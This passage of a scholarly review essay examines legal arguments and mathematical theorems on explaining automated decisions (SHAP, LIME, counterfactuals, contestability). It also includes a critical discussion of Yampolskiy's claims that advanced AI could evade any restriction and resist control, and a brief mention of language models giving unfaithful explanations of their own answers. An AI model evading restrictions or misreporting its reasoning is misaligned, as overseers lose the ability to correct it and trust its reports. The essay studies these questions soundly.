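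This argument underestimates how much a duty to explain affects the people who build the system. *The Case Against Explainability* accepts that it may influence designers, but supposes the influence is probably small. O'Shaughnessy quotes a lending officer who had to consider how each variable would look in public, which suggests the influence is larger. But the duty will have this effect only if the company expects to have to give the true reasons.

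In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) argues that European law gives companies too little reason to expect this. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU treated the mathematical formula as too technical to count as an explanation. The company therefore selects what the applicant sees, and it would rather placate her than help her win. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This conclusion is slightly unfair to the Court, which required companies to explain the principles "actually applied", but he is right that an applicant usually cannot tell whether a company has done so.

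### Rationalisations and simpler models

Explanations can be inaccurate even when a company is honest. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) base their argument on how common post-hoc methods work. Suppose a lender uses an opaque model, *f*. A post-hoc method builds a second, simpler model, *h*, that imitates *f* as closely as possible. If *h* always gave the same answer as *f*, the lender could discard *f* and use *h*. So *h* must sometimes differ from *f*, and an explanation based on *h* may not describe how *f* reached its decision.

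LIME, a popular method of this kind, imitates the opaque model only near one case. It looks for the simple model that minimises the sum of the mismatch with *f* near that case and a penalty for complexity. Someone has to decide what counts as near and how to measure complexity. Neither choice has a single mathematically correct answer, so one applicant could receive different explanations of the same refusal.

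Babic and Cohen illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, an admissions test. They invented data for 150 applicants and fitted two models. A simple linear model misclassified nine applicants, and a small neural network misclassified six. They then explained the network with a straight line that imitated it well for average applicants. According to the line, an applicant with a very high LSAT score of 175 needed a grade average of about 3.0. The network required about 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the explanation would have aimed too low.

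Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would draw a new line for that applicant, so this example alone does not show that LIME would mislead her. They argue more persuasively that the lines can contradict one another. Two rejected applicants could each receive an explanation under which the school should have admitted the other. Babic and Cohen compare the method to a court clerk who notices that every prisoner granted parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma. The clerk tells a prisoner without a diploma that the judge refused him because he lacked one. That explanation fits the morning's decisions, but the judge may never have considered diplomas.

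Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has argued that a bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant a legitimate reason consistent with the facts, such as a low income, even if this was not the reason for the algorithm's decision. Babic and Cohen reply with an example in which two reasons are both legitimate, but only the true one helps someone predict what happens next. Two pilots are flying one behind the other, and the leader slows because of thick cloud. If he says he slowed because of the distance between the planes, the pilot behind will not expect him to slow at the next cloud, and they may crash.

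They also imagine a judge who cites a lack of remorse to justify harsher sentences, but only for Black defendants. Each sentence has an acceptable reason, so someone has to compare the cases to see the discrimination. This is a strong answer to Hadfield, because regulators often want explanations in order to find such patterns.

Babic and Cohen would make interpretable models the default and expect anyone who prefers an opaque one to show evidence that it is more suitable. They admit that this may reduce accuracy, because limiting developers to a smaller set of models can exclude the most accurate one. The loss is sometimes negligible. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours interpretable models, points to a three-rule model that predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as the proprietary tool COMPAS. For image recognition or genetic data, with millions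 of variables, a simple model may do considerably worse. Babic and Cohen therefore oppose a general ban on opaque models, but would accept some loss of accuracy in criminal justice or in deciding who receives a donated organ.

Their criticism works best against explanations from an imitation of the model. A lender can also change one figure in an application and run the real model again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the resulting counterfactual is true of that model, even if the model is opaque. But it covers only that one change and may no longer hold after the model is updated.

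### Justifying the decision

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that companies should justify their decisions instead of explaining their models. A consumer needs information she can act on and arguments she can answer, but technical methods give her weights and scores designed for developers. Górski concludes that the right to an explanation must include a justification, meaning an argument from the relevant facts and rules to the decision.

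He compares this to what people expect from a judge, whom nobody asks for a record of which neurons fired or where her mind wandered during the hearing. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to simply say that the score decided the matter. Gillis and Simons make a related argument about the GDPR. They think the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom, and they care more about holding whole systems accountable than about explaining models to isolated individuals.

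The pilots are a problem for Górski too. A bank could write a sound justification for a refusal even if its model based the refusal on something else. He suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications, with a layer of logical rules to constrain them. That would make it very easy to produce good arguments, whether or not they had anything to do with the decision. A consumer can use a justification to argue that a refusal was unreasonable, but she or a regulator needs evidence about the model to find out whether it relied on her immigration status.

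One way around this is to give the AI a smaller role. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues against uses in which the system largely makes the decision and a person merely checks the output. A person who makes the decision herself can explain it, even if an opaque system supported it. For example, a radiologist might let a model choose which scans she reads first, then make and explain each diagnosis herself. This is a good solution where it is practical, but a company that adopted AI to save on staff will be tempted to let the system decide and leave the person only nominally in charge.

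### Putting the work on the wrong people

Even a faithful explanation helps only if someone uses it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, object that individual rights have historically placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan must know about the right, request the information, understand it and challenge the company. If most people cannot do this, a right to an explanation will leave most faults uncorrected. Better explanations might even make matters worse by encouraging a "transparency fallacy", the illusion that people have a remedy.

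Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review, public repositories of models and agencies that act on users' behalf. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Kaminski (2019) argues that the GDPR already contains a broader system of accountability, which the debate about individual explanations has obscured. Pamuk argues that both counterfactuals and transparency still leave the public dependent on experts and officials. She wants governments to publish intelligible information about how their systems distribute benefits and burdens.

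CK's long fight over a ten-euro phone contract supports Edwards and Veale's argument, but it also shows why individual rights are worth keeping. A regulator who examined only average error rates would probably have missed the mismatch between the credit standing the agency showed CK and the decision to refuse her the contract. Individuals sometimes hold the only evidence of a fault, and they need an authority that can act on it.

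### Seeing the code, knowing the rule

Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding an organisation to account. Even experts cannot always tell from code what a program will do, and outsiders may not know whether the organisation really runs the code it has published. An organisation can instead use cryptography to show that it followed its own rule. Before making any decisions, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it. Later, it can prove mathematically that it applied the same rule to everyone.

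This method is an ingenious answer to trade secrecy, but somebody must still decide which properties an organisation has to prove, and that person may need to see the rule first. Earnest, for example, could have used it to prove that it applied its alleged knockout rule to every applicant with the relevant immigration status, but that proof would not have made the rule lawful.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, question whether people who can see inside a system will understand it and be able to govern it. A company can hide a problem in a mass of documents, or reveal it to people who have no power to act on it. An algorithm also operates alongside staff, data and institutions, so examining the code alone may miss the cause of a harm. These problems are a reason to give access to people with the skill to examine a system and the authority to demand changes, rather than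 a reason for secrecy.

People may be able to follow a model's rule without seeing why it should predict anything. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes such non-intuitive models from inscrutable ones. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) quotes a definition of inscrutable models as those whose rules are too complex and numerous for people to grasp. An employer might, for instance, reject applicants with low credit scores, a rule that is easy to understand but does not explain why a credit score should indicate a good employee. Vredenburgh uses the same example, noting that credit scores are doubtful evidence of trustworthiness.

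An interpretable model would reveal the employer's rule, but the rule might still not make sense. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they chose the data, the target and the variables. This record would let outsiders challenge the judgement behind a rule. But people may rely on intuition to assess it, and so reject a strange pattern that is real, as some surprising medical predictors are, or accept a familiar one that only matches a prejudice.

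### Foreseeing harm

The arguments so far mostly concern how people are treated after a decision. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, starts instead from unpredictability. Negligence law generally holds people liable for harm they should reasonably have foreseen. An AI system may find a solution no person would have considered, and its designers may even have built it to do so. If that solution causes harm, a court could decide that the harm was unforeseeable and leave the victim without compensation. Scherer treats control as a separate problem, because the person legally responsible for a system may be unable to stop it, and in the worst case nobody can.

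Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), argues that the law should not require users to foresee what they cannot. People predict one another fairly well because they share a biology and many experiences. AI systems often sound human but fail in ways that people do not expect. Their producers could discover many of these failures with enough time and money, but currently have little incentive to look. The paradox is that the people best able to foresee the harm are the least inclined to do so. In a lawsuit Rane cites over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention and intervened, but the jury was not persuaded.

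She proposes that courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A producer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of the system's behaviour, independent tests on a representative range of real uses, and data and code that others can check. A new use of an approved model would need its own review. Courts would also ask whether a person could override the system.

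This makes openness about tests more valuable than an explanation of any one output. How well this openness works depends on which dangers courts count as foreseeable. If a producer is liable only for dangers it knew about, it has a reason not to test. Rane would prevent this "willful blindness" by making testing and disclosure compulsory, so that courts could also ask what a producer should have known. Her proposal still does not cover harm that careful testing would have missed. The EU's new product liability rules partly close this gap, because the injured person does not have to prove negligence.

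### Claims that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, goes much further than Scherer or Rane. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* and earlier papers, he argues that the limits on explaining, predicting and controlling advanced AI are fundamental. If he is right, regulators should not expect any amount of explanation to make such systems safe.

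His argument for unpredictability is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a system more intelligent than she is. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the system. That contradicts the starting assumption, so she cannot predict every decision. The conclusion is plausible, but it applies only to predicting exact decisions. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves, yet she can predict that it will beat her. She can also predict that it will not delete her files if it has no access to them. Regulators mostly need predictions of this broader kind.

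Yampolskiy argues that a complete account of a very complex model would be too complex for people to understand, while a simplified account would be inaccurate. Here he treats every omission as a failure, but a partial account can be enough to act on, as it was for Jer Crane at PocketOS.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments against control uses a paradox. If someone orders a perfectly obedient AI to disobey, it fails whether it obeys or not. This proves that no system can carry out every conceivable order, but people only need to be able to prevent, stop or correct harmful behaviour, and an off switch can work even on a machine that cannot follow paradoxical commands. Yampolskiy also worries that a sufficiently capable system would find a way around any restriction. That objection is more serious, but logic alone cannot settle it, because the answer depends on what systems can do and how well people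 restrict them.

An essay in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, makes a milder argument. Developers grow neural networks more than they design them, and the essay draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them, even with perfect information about them. The essay concludes that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable, but that engineers will probably make them fairly predictable. If Wolfram's idea is true of neural networks, regulators have even more reason to insist that producers run their systems in realistic tests before release.

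### Judges, medicines and the alternatives to explanation

Many people think it unfair to hold machines to a standard of explanation that humans don't have to meet. Jurors need not give reasons, and judges may not know their own motives. Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than similar areas of policy receive.

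Babic and Cohen answer that the law tolerates this in judges because judges cannot avoid it, whereas developers often can, by choosing a model whose reasons are visible. This argument works for credit scoring, where simple models often do well, but not for tasks that only an opaque model can perform. In both cases, people also have much less experience of how AI systems go wrong than of how other people do, and the legal system has built appeals, deliberation and professional discipline around that long experience of human error. One faulty model can also repeat its error across an entire market.

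The comparison with medicines is more favourable to opaque systems. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed that it helps, even though there is no settled account of how it works. Babic and Cohen mention that the US Food and Drug Administration has also cleared many medical devices that use black-box models. For a model that reads scans, a good trial may well be more valuable than an explanation of how the model works.

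Trials work for medicines because the drug stays the same and doctors can see which patients recover. A producer may update an AI agent every few weeks, and the agent will meet situations that no trial included. A lender can see which of its loans went bad, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Patients can also usually decline a drug, whereas rejected applicants have no say in which model judged them.

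Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract. Outcome tests can show that a system rejects one group far more often than another, even if nobody understands why. They require access to the system or its records, so this approach still depends on openness. They also do little to help a person wrongly refused by an otherwise accurate system.

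Scherer proposed a form of licensing in which a public agency would certify AI systems as safe. Producers of certified systems would face only limited liability, while those who sold uncertified systems would be strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence. This would give producers a financial reason to submit to inspection without a ban on uncertified systems. The difficulty is deciding whether a certificate should cover later versions of a system. If it doesn't, producers must return to the agency after every significant update, but if it does, the agency is certifying systems it has not inspected.

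Liability without certification requires the least from regulators, since they do not have to understand a system before it goes on sale. Producers who expect to pay for harm can decide whether to spend money on testing, simpler models or better off-switches. It works badly when the harm is irreversible or the producer cannot pay. It also works badly for harms as small as CK's, because so few people sue that a company can treat the occasional loss in court as a cost of business.

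## Mathematical results on what an explanation can reveal

Babic and Cohen's imaginary law school shows that a post-hoc explanation can mislead an applicant, but one example cannot show how general the problem is. Several groups of computer scientists have looked for proofs. They mainly ask what a person can safely conclude about a model's other decisions from an explanation of one decision. A regulator needs such conclusions to predict a system's behaviour, and a rejected applicant needs them to plan her next application.

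### How SHAP divides up a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the feature attribution method SHAP. A feature is one item of input, such as income or age. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a lender's model has scored an applicant. The calculation starts from the model's average score across all applicants. An analyst then fixes some of the applicant's features at their true values, lets the others vary as they do among applicants in general, and averages the scores again. Call this new average v(*S*), where *S* is the set of fixed features. If the average rises when the analyst also fixes her income, income gets the credit for the rise. But the size of the rise can depend on which features the analyst has already fixed, so SHAP takes a weighted average over all the possibilities:

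φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ v(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − v(*S*) ]

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature *j*, *d* is the number of features, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. The weights have the same effect as fixing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the results. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties.

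### Two models with the same explanation

A hypothetical lender looks at only two features, a steady job and a clean repayment record. Each applicant has or lacks each feature, and all four combinations are equally common. The lender might use model *f*, which gives a score of 1 for both features and 0 otherwise, or model *g*, which gives 1 for both features, 0.5 for one and −1 for neither.

Suppose an applicant has both. Under *f*, the average score is 0.25. Fixing her job raises it to 0.5, and then fixing her repayment record raises it to 1. Her job therefore contributes 0.25 if fixed first and 0.5 if fixed second, so its attribution is the mean, 0.375. Under *g*, the contributions are 0.5 and 0.25, so the attribution is the same.

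| | Model *f* | Model *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Score with one feature | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with neither | 0 | −1 |
| Average score of all applicants | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average after fixing one of her features | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Attribution of each of her features | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Suppose the lender approves every score above 0.4. An applicant with a steady job but a poor repayment record scores 0 under *f* and is refused, but scores 0.5 under *g* and gets the loan. Someone who had seen the first applicant's score and attributions could not have predicted which decision this applicant would get, even though the attributions were exactly right.

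The explanation did let the recipient rule out a model that used only the job, since that model would have produced attributions of 0.5 and 0. But to tell *f* from *g*, she would do better to ask the lender to run its model on an applicant with one of the two features.

### Searching for the nearest different result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU later hinted might be enough in CK's case. A computer starts from the applicant's data, *x*, and searches for the smallest change, *v*, that would alter the decision, *c*:

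minimise ‖*v*‖ subject to *c*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *c*(*x*)

The search needs only the model's outputs, but someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, ‖*v*‖. For example, it isn't obvious how many dollars of income should count as much as one more year in a job.

In the example above, a counterfactual would succeed where SHAP failed. The applicant with both features would have been refused under *f* if she had lacked either one, but under *g* only if she had lacked both. This works because, with only two yes/no features, all the possible changes are easy to check. With dozens of features, companies generally use a search that finds a fairly close alternative. Such a search doesn't guarantee that the alternative is the closest, which matters a great deal.

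### What makes an explanation informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for an explanation to add information beyond the decision itself. It represents the recipient's background knowledge as the set of all models the company might be using. When the recipient learns the output in her case, she can discard every model that would have given a different output, which leaves a set *A*. With the explanation, she can also discard every model that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, *B*.

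To test whether the second step helped, one can draw some other cases at random and list every pattern of outputs that the models in *A* could give for them, then do the same for *B*. The explanation is informative if the list for *B* has a nonzero chance of being shorter. Excluding a single pattern is enough. Günther and colleagues proved that, if the recipient cannot put any limit on the model's complexity, several common methods fail to meet even this seemingly weak requirement.

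The simplest case is a gradient, which shows how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly. If the recipient knows that the model is linear, meaning that its graph is a straight line or flat surface, she can work out the whole model from one score and one gradient. But if the graph may have wiggles too small to make any practical difference to the scores, the gradient at her own point could be almost anything, whatever the model does elsewhere. She then can't use it to learn how the model scores other cases.

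SHAP takes in more of the model than a gradient does, but an applicant's attributions still depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of cases that share at least one exact value with her. This is because the calculation always fixes at least one of her features, except when it takes that average. If the features are continuous, like an income measured to any fraction of a cent, a randomly chosen second applicant will almost certainly share none of her values. A decision tree of unlimited depth could give the second applicant any score without changing the first applicant's explanation.

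Real data are often less continuous than this. Many applicants share an age in years or an employment status, and the theorem does not directly cover such features. (The two-feature example illustrates the same problem, but it is not an instance of the theorem.)

How much a counterfactual explanation reveals depends on whether the search found the nearest case with a different decision. If it did, everyone closer to the applicant than that case gets the same decision as she does, which is informative even about a very complicated model. If the search found some other case with a different decision, she learns how the model treats one hypothetical person and nothing about how it treats other people.

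### Knowing that the model is simple

The same methods become informative when the recipient knows enough about the model's limits. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, because a tree with at most *K* levels of branching has at most 2ᴷ endpoints and so cannot fit every possible pattern of outputs while also producing the right attributions. Gradients are informative if the recipient knows that they are bounded and cannot change too abruptly between cases. An ordinary counterfactual is informative if the company also reveals the model's score for it to a recipient who knows how fast scores can change, and who can then infer that the model would approve similar people too.

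An explanation could still provide very little information. The proof for trees uses a sample larger than the number of endpoints, and a tree with 30 levels can have more than a billion endpoints. Every real model has some limit on its complexity, so a company could truthfully state a limit that helps nobody. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a minimum requirement and does not measure how useful an explanation is.

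The definition is also strict in one respect, because it requires that the recipient be able to rule out a pattern with certainty. An anchor, another common type of explanation, gives a simple rule and the share of cases for which it holds. For example, a lender might state that it refuses 99% of applicants with an income below $20,000 and debts above $5,000. Under the definition, this is uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, since any particular handful of applicants could fall into the remaining 1%. Only an anchor with no exceptions is informative about such trees. Yet anyone advising a new applicant in that group would want to know the 99% figure.

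An "uninformative" explanation may still help its recipient make a guess, but it does not let her rule out any pattern of decisions. That is a serious weakness if she has to prove something, and collecting any finite number of honest, clearly presented explanations does not remove it. Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can help people explore data or debug code, where a wrong hint may do little harm.

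### Whether a higher income would help

An applicant may want to know only whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as an average. Second, if the model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution.

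Suppose the applicant uses some rule for reading the attributions, such as treating a positive number as a sign that more income will help. Let *a* be the rule's guaranteed success rate across all models for which more income does help, and *b* its guaranteed success rate across all models for which it hurts. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich set, and ordinary neural networks meet this assumption.

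The proof relies on SHAP's use of cases far from the applicant's. Near the applicant's income, one model's score can rise with income while another's falls. Changing how each model scores people with very different incomes can still give both models the same attribution. The recipient cannot tell from that attribution which model produced it.

A positive SHAP attribution for income therefore does not mean that more income would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the model ignores income. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials in which scientists took attributions near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival risk. Such a conclusion could affect which patients get into a trial.

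A guarantee across all possible models is a strict requirement, and a trained model might behave much better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested narrower cases. For a very simple family of curves, they proved that the attribution would point in the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications, and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of small changes in a feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

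The alternative they recommend is to run the model repeatedly on slightly different inputs. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the output depends on a certain feature, and knows that it cannot change faster than some rate *L*. She tries *n* random values of the feature within a range δ. If the output really does vary by at least ε, her chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

She will never raise a false alarm about a feature that makes no difference. With *L* = 1, a range of 5% and a smallest relevant change of 1%, the formula gives a chance above 90% after five tries. The number of tries needed grows very quickly if she tests several features in combination. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. A regulator with access to the model could easily run that many tests, but a rejected applicant usually couldn't run even five.

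### Good advice that changes abruptly

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that no attribution method can provide both recourse and robustness for every model. Recourse means advice that lets an affected person obtain a different result by changing her own circumstances. Robustness, which also seems reasonable to want, means that two nearly identical people receive nearly identical explanations.

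The simplest example is the function *f*(*x*) = *x*², whose graph is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. Someone who wants a higher score should move left if she is left of zero and right if she is right of it. An explanation that changes smoothly from "left" to "right" must pass through a point where it recommends neither. A person at that point could raise her score by moving in either direction, but the explanation does not show her how.

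Van Erven had met a similar problem when he applied for a new Dutch railways card and could not work out why the system kept rejecting his photograph. The three researchers devised a hypothetical photo checker that requires enough contrast between a person and the background. For one rejected photo, every attribution method they tried produced a blank, uniform map, although a darker background would have made the photo acceptable.

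Counterfactuals provide recourse whenever it is within the person's reach, but they can change abruptly between similar people. Imagine that a model rejects everyone inside a circle. Two almost identical people, one just left of the centre and one just right of it, would correctly be advised to leave on opposite sides. A regulator who finds such a pair cannot assume that the explanations are false. Laboratory tests have found much instability in real explanation methods, and some of it may be harmless in this way.

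Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before stability, which is surely right for someone who needs a loan. They suggest giving people several options instead of one, because a list can change gradually even when the single best option jumps. The conflict between recourse and stability also disappears for some simple models, such as a linear one with a single preferred outcome.

### Complete explanations of complex systems

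The results so far concern particular methods, and someone might still hope to invent a better one. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a theorem that applies to explanations of any kind, including ones in plain language. They show that four things cannot all be true:

- The system works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can understand its explanation.
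- The explanation is completely faithful.

They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a computer could use it to work out the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They assume that an explanation cannot be extremely long, because people can read and remember only so much, but they do not otherwise try to define what people can understand.

To measure complexity, they use the length of the shortest computer program that produces the correct answer, *y*, from the question, *x*. This length is the Kolmogorov complexity, *C*(*y* | *x*). Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the AI system gives to the correct answer, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation when written in computer code. Then

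−log *Q*(*y* | *x*) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on the system or the question. The first term is small when the system performs well. If the correct answer is complex, ℓ therefore has to be large.

Someone with a completely faithful explanation of a system can calculate the system's probabilities. A good system gives the correct answer a high probability, so this person needs only a little extra information to pick it out. The explanation and the extra information together amount to a program that produces the answer, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest such program.

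Repetition cannot make a long explanation manageable, because a short program could generate a very repetitive explanation, and the theorem rules out short versions too. This gives a precise form to Yampolskiy's argument that a full account of a complex model would be too complex for people to understand. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete and ask for the parts that matter in a given application.

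That advice is sensible, but the theorem matters mainly for systems that produce long, complex outputs, such as essays, images or computer code. A lender's decision is either yes or no, and a very short program can print either word. *C*(*y* | *x*) is therefore always small, and the inequality sets no meaningful minimum on the length of an explanation. Even for systems with complex outputs, nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment, so a regulator cannot use the theorem to work out how long a particular explanation would have to be.

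### Showing that a decision was wrong

An applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake wants the decision reversed, not advice on how to improve. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats contesting a decision as a separate problem from recourse. Recourse means helping the applicant change, on the assumption that the refusal was correct, whereas contesting the refusal requires evidence that it was wrong.

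They define a mistake by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold, τ. If *p*(*x*) is the true chance for people with the applicant's features, *x*, the bank should approve her when *p*(*x*) > τ. But it has only a model's estimate of *p* and a record of *x*, and an error in either can lead the bank to the wrong decision. Rejecting her can also be correct given *x* but wrong about her, because she would have repaid.

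Ordinary explanations give weak evidence of such mistakes. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant, and everyone agrees that the two should get the same decision. One of the decisions must then be wrong, but it might be the hypothetical approval rather than the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that counterfactuals and anchors, combined with correct intuitions of this kind, can establish only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the case being explained.

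LIME provides even less. If it shows that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, she may reasonably suspect a fault. Under suitable conditions, this result proves that some of the model's probability estimates are inaccurate. It does not prove that any decision is wrong, because a slightly inaccurate estimate may still fall on the correct side of the threshold. Almost every predictive model has some errors, so a bank could accept this evidence and still refuse the loan.

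Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of information that would give an applicant a better case. The simplest is the data the bank holds about her, and a chance to run the model on corrected data. If the bank has recorded someone else's debts under her name, and the model approves her once they are removed, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without rejecting its own model's output.

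She could also present evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, for example, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that using additional evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision-maker interprets it optimally. Real institutions will not interpret it optimally. A bank often has no model for weighing an unusual document, so somebody has to read it and use their judgement.

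The third kind of information is how other, equally good models would have decided. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers used to start it, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models and 60 approve the applicant. Either those 60 or the other 40 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has roughly a 40% chance or more of being wrong.

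This argument shows that the decision to refuse the applicant may have depended on an arbitrary choice, which seems a good reason for a person to look at her case again. It is weaker than a corrected record, because it does not show which group of models is wrong and the estimate assumes that her data are accurate.

### How much evidence a review should require

Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. For them, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. An applicant might therefore still get a review by using a counterfactual that cannot prove a mistake.

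The clearest case is discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If an employer's model rejected an applicant but would have offered him an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has strong grounds for demanding a review. A company that chooses which explanation to give can hide this by telling him that another year of experience would have been enough. Both explanations may be true, and the one about experience is better advice for his next application, but it is far less useful for challenging the decision.

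Checking for discrimination can require many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

In other cases, a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find the fault. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual that happened to mention the ratio would alert her, but one about the size of her deposit would not. It would be much easier for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it was correct.

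They also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model considers at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The pattern is plausible because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case requires him to avoid too much iron. The explanation helps him show that the pattern does not fit him, if he knows enough medicine to see why.

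Huang and Grote propose letting affected people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from trained case workers. Kyle Behm, for instance, could have asked what would have happened if he had done better on the personality test. This resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run the model repeatedly, but with far fewer runs. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. A regulator bound by confidentiality could have much wider access.

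### What the theorems leave open

None of these results rules out a reliable answer to a narrow question. The Massachusetts Attorney General could ask whether one of Earnest's models used the default rate at an applicant's school without having a complete account of the models. An inspector can answer such a question by reading the list of variables, or by changing one input and rerunning the model. Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not apply to partial explanations of this kind.

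Suzuki and Wang also don't prove how much shorter an explanation could be if it were allowed to be slightly wrong, and they leave this question to future research. An explanation that held in 99% of cases might be short enough to read and good enough for many purposes, or it might be nearly as long as the complete one. A regulator would also need to know which cases it got wrong, since 1% of all applicants could include most members of a small minority.

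Explanations of how a system treats a whole population have a similar problem. Analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to see which features matter most. Günther and colleagues' result for any finite number of explanations shows that these averages cannot give certainty about an unrestricted model, but they have not worked out which conclusions the averages can make probable. Regulators rarely have certainty anyway, and if they use outcome tests of the kind Taylor recommends, they can at least calculate a margin of error with ordinary statistics.

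The theorems are mostly encouraging for interpretable models. SHAP becomes informative for models such as short decision trees, although a company that uses one could just show people the tree. This supports Babic and Cohen's preference for interpretable models where they are accurate enough. Where they are not, a regulator could still require the producer to state and prove a limit on how abruptly the model's outputs can change, so that an inspector would know how far she could generalise from the cases she had tested.

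## Laboratory tests of whether explanations are true to the model

An explanation method with good mathematical properties can still fail in practice. It may give a different explanation each time it runs, a company may pick the method whose explanation it likes best, and a language model explaining its own answer may leave out what actually changed that answer. Researchers can test for these problems without human subjects because they control the model and can rerun it as often as they like.

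### One refusal, two explanations

SHAP uses other people's records to fill in the features it isn't holding fixed. Using everyone in the dataset is slow, so analysts commonly draw a sample of about 100. A different sample can produce a different explanation.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much an explanation changes with the sample of people used to produce it. They kept the model and the applicant the same, drew five samples of 100 people, and compared every pair of the five resulting explanations. In one example based on German credit data, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. The first run gives the main factors as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length, while the second gives savings, checking account status and credit history.

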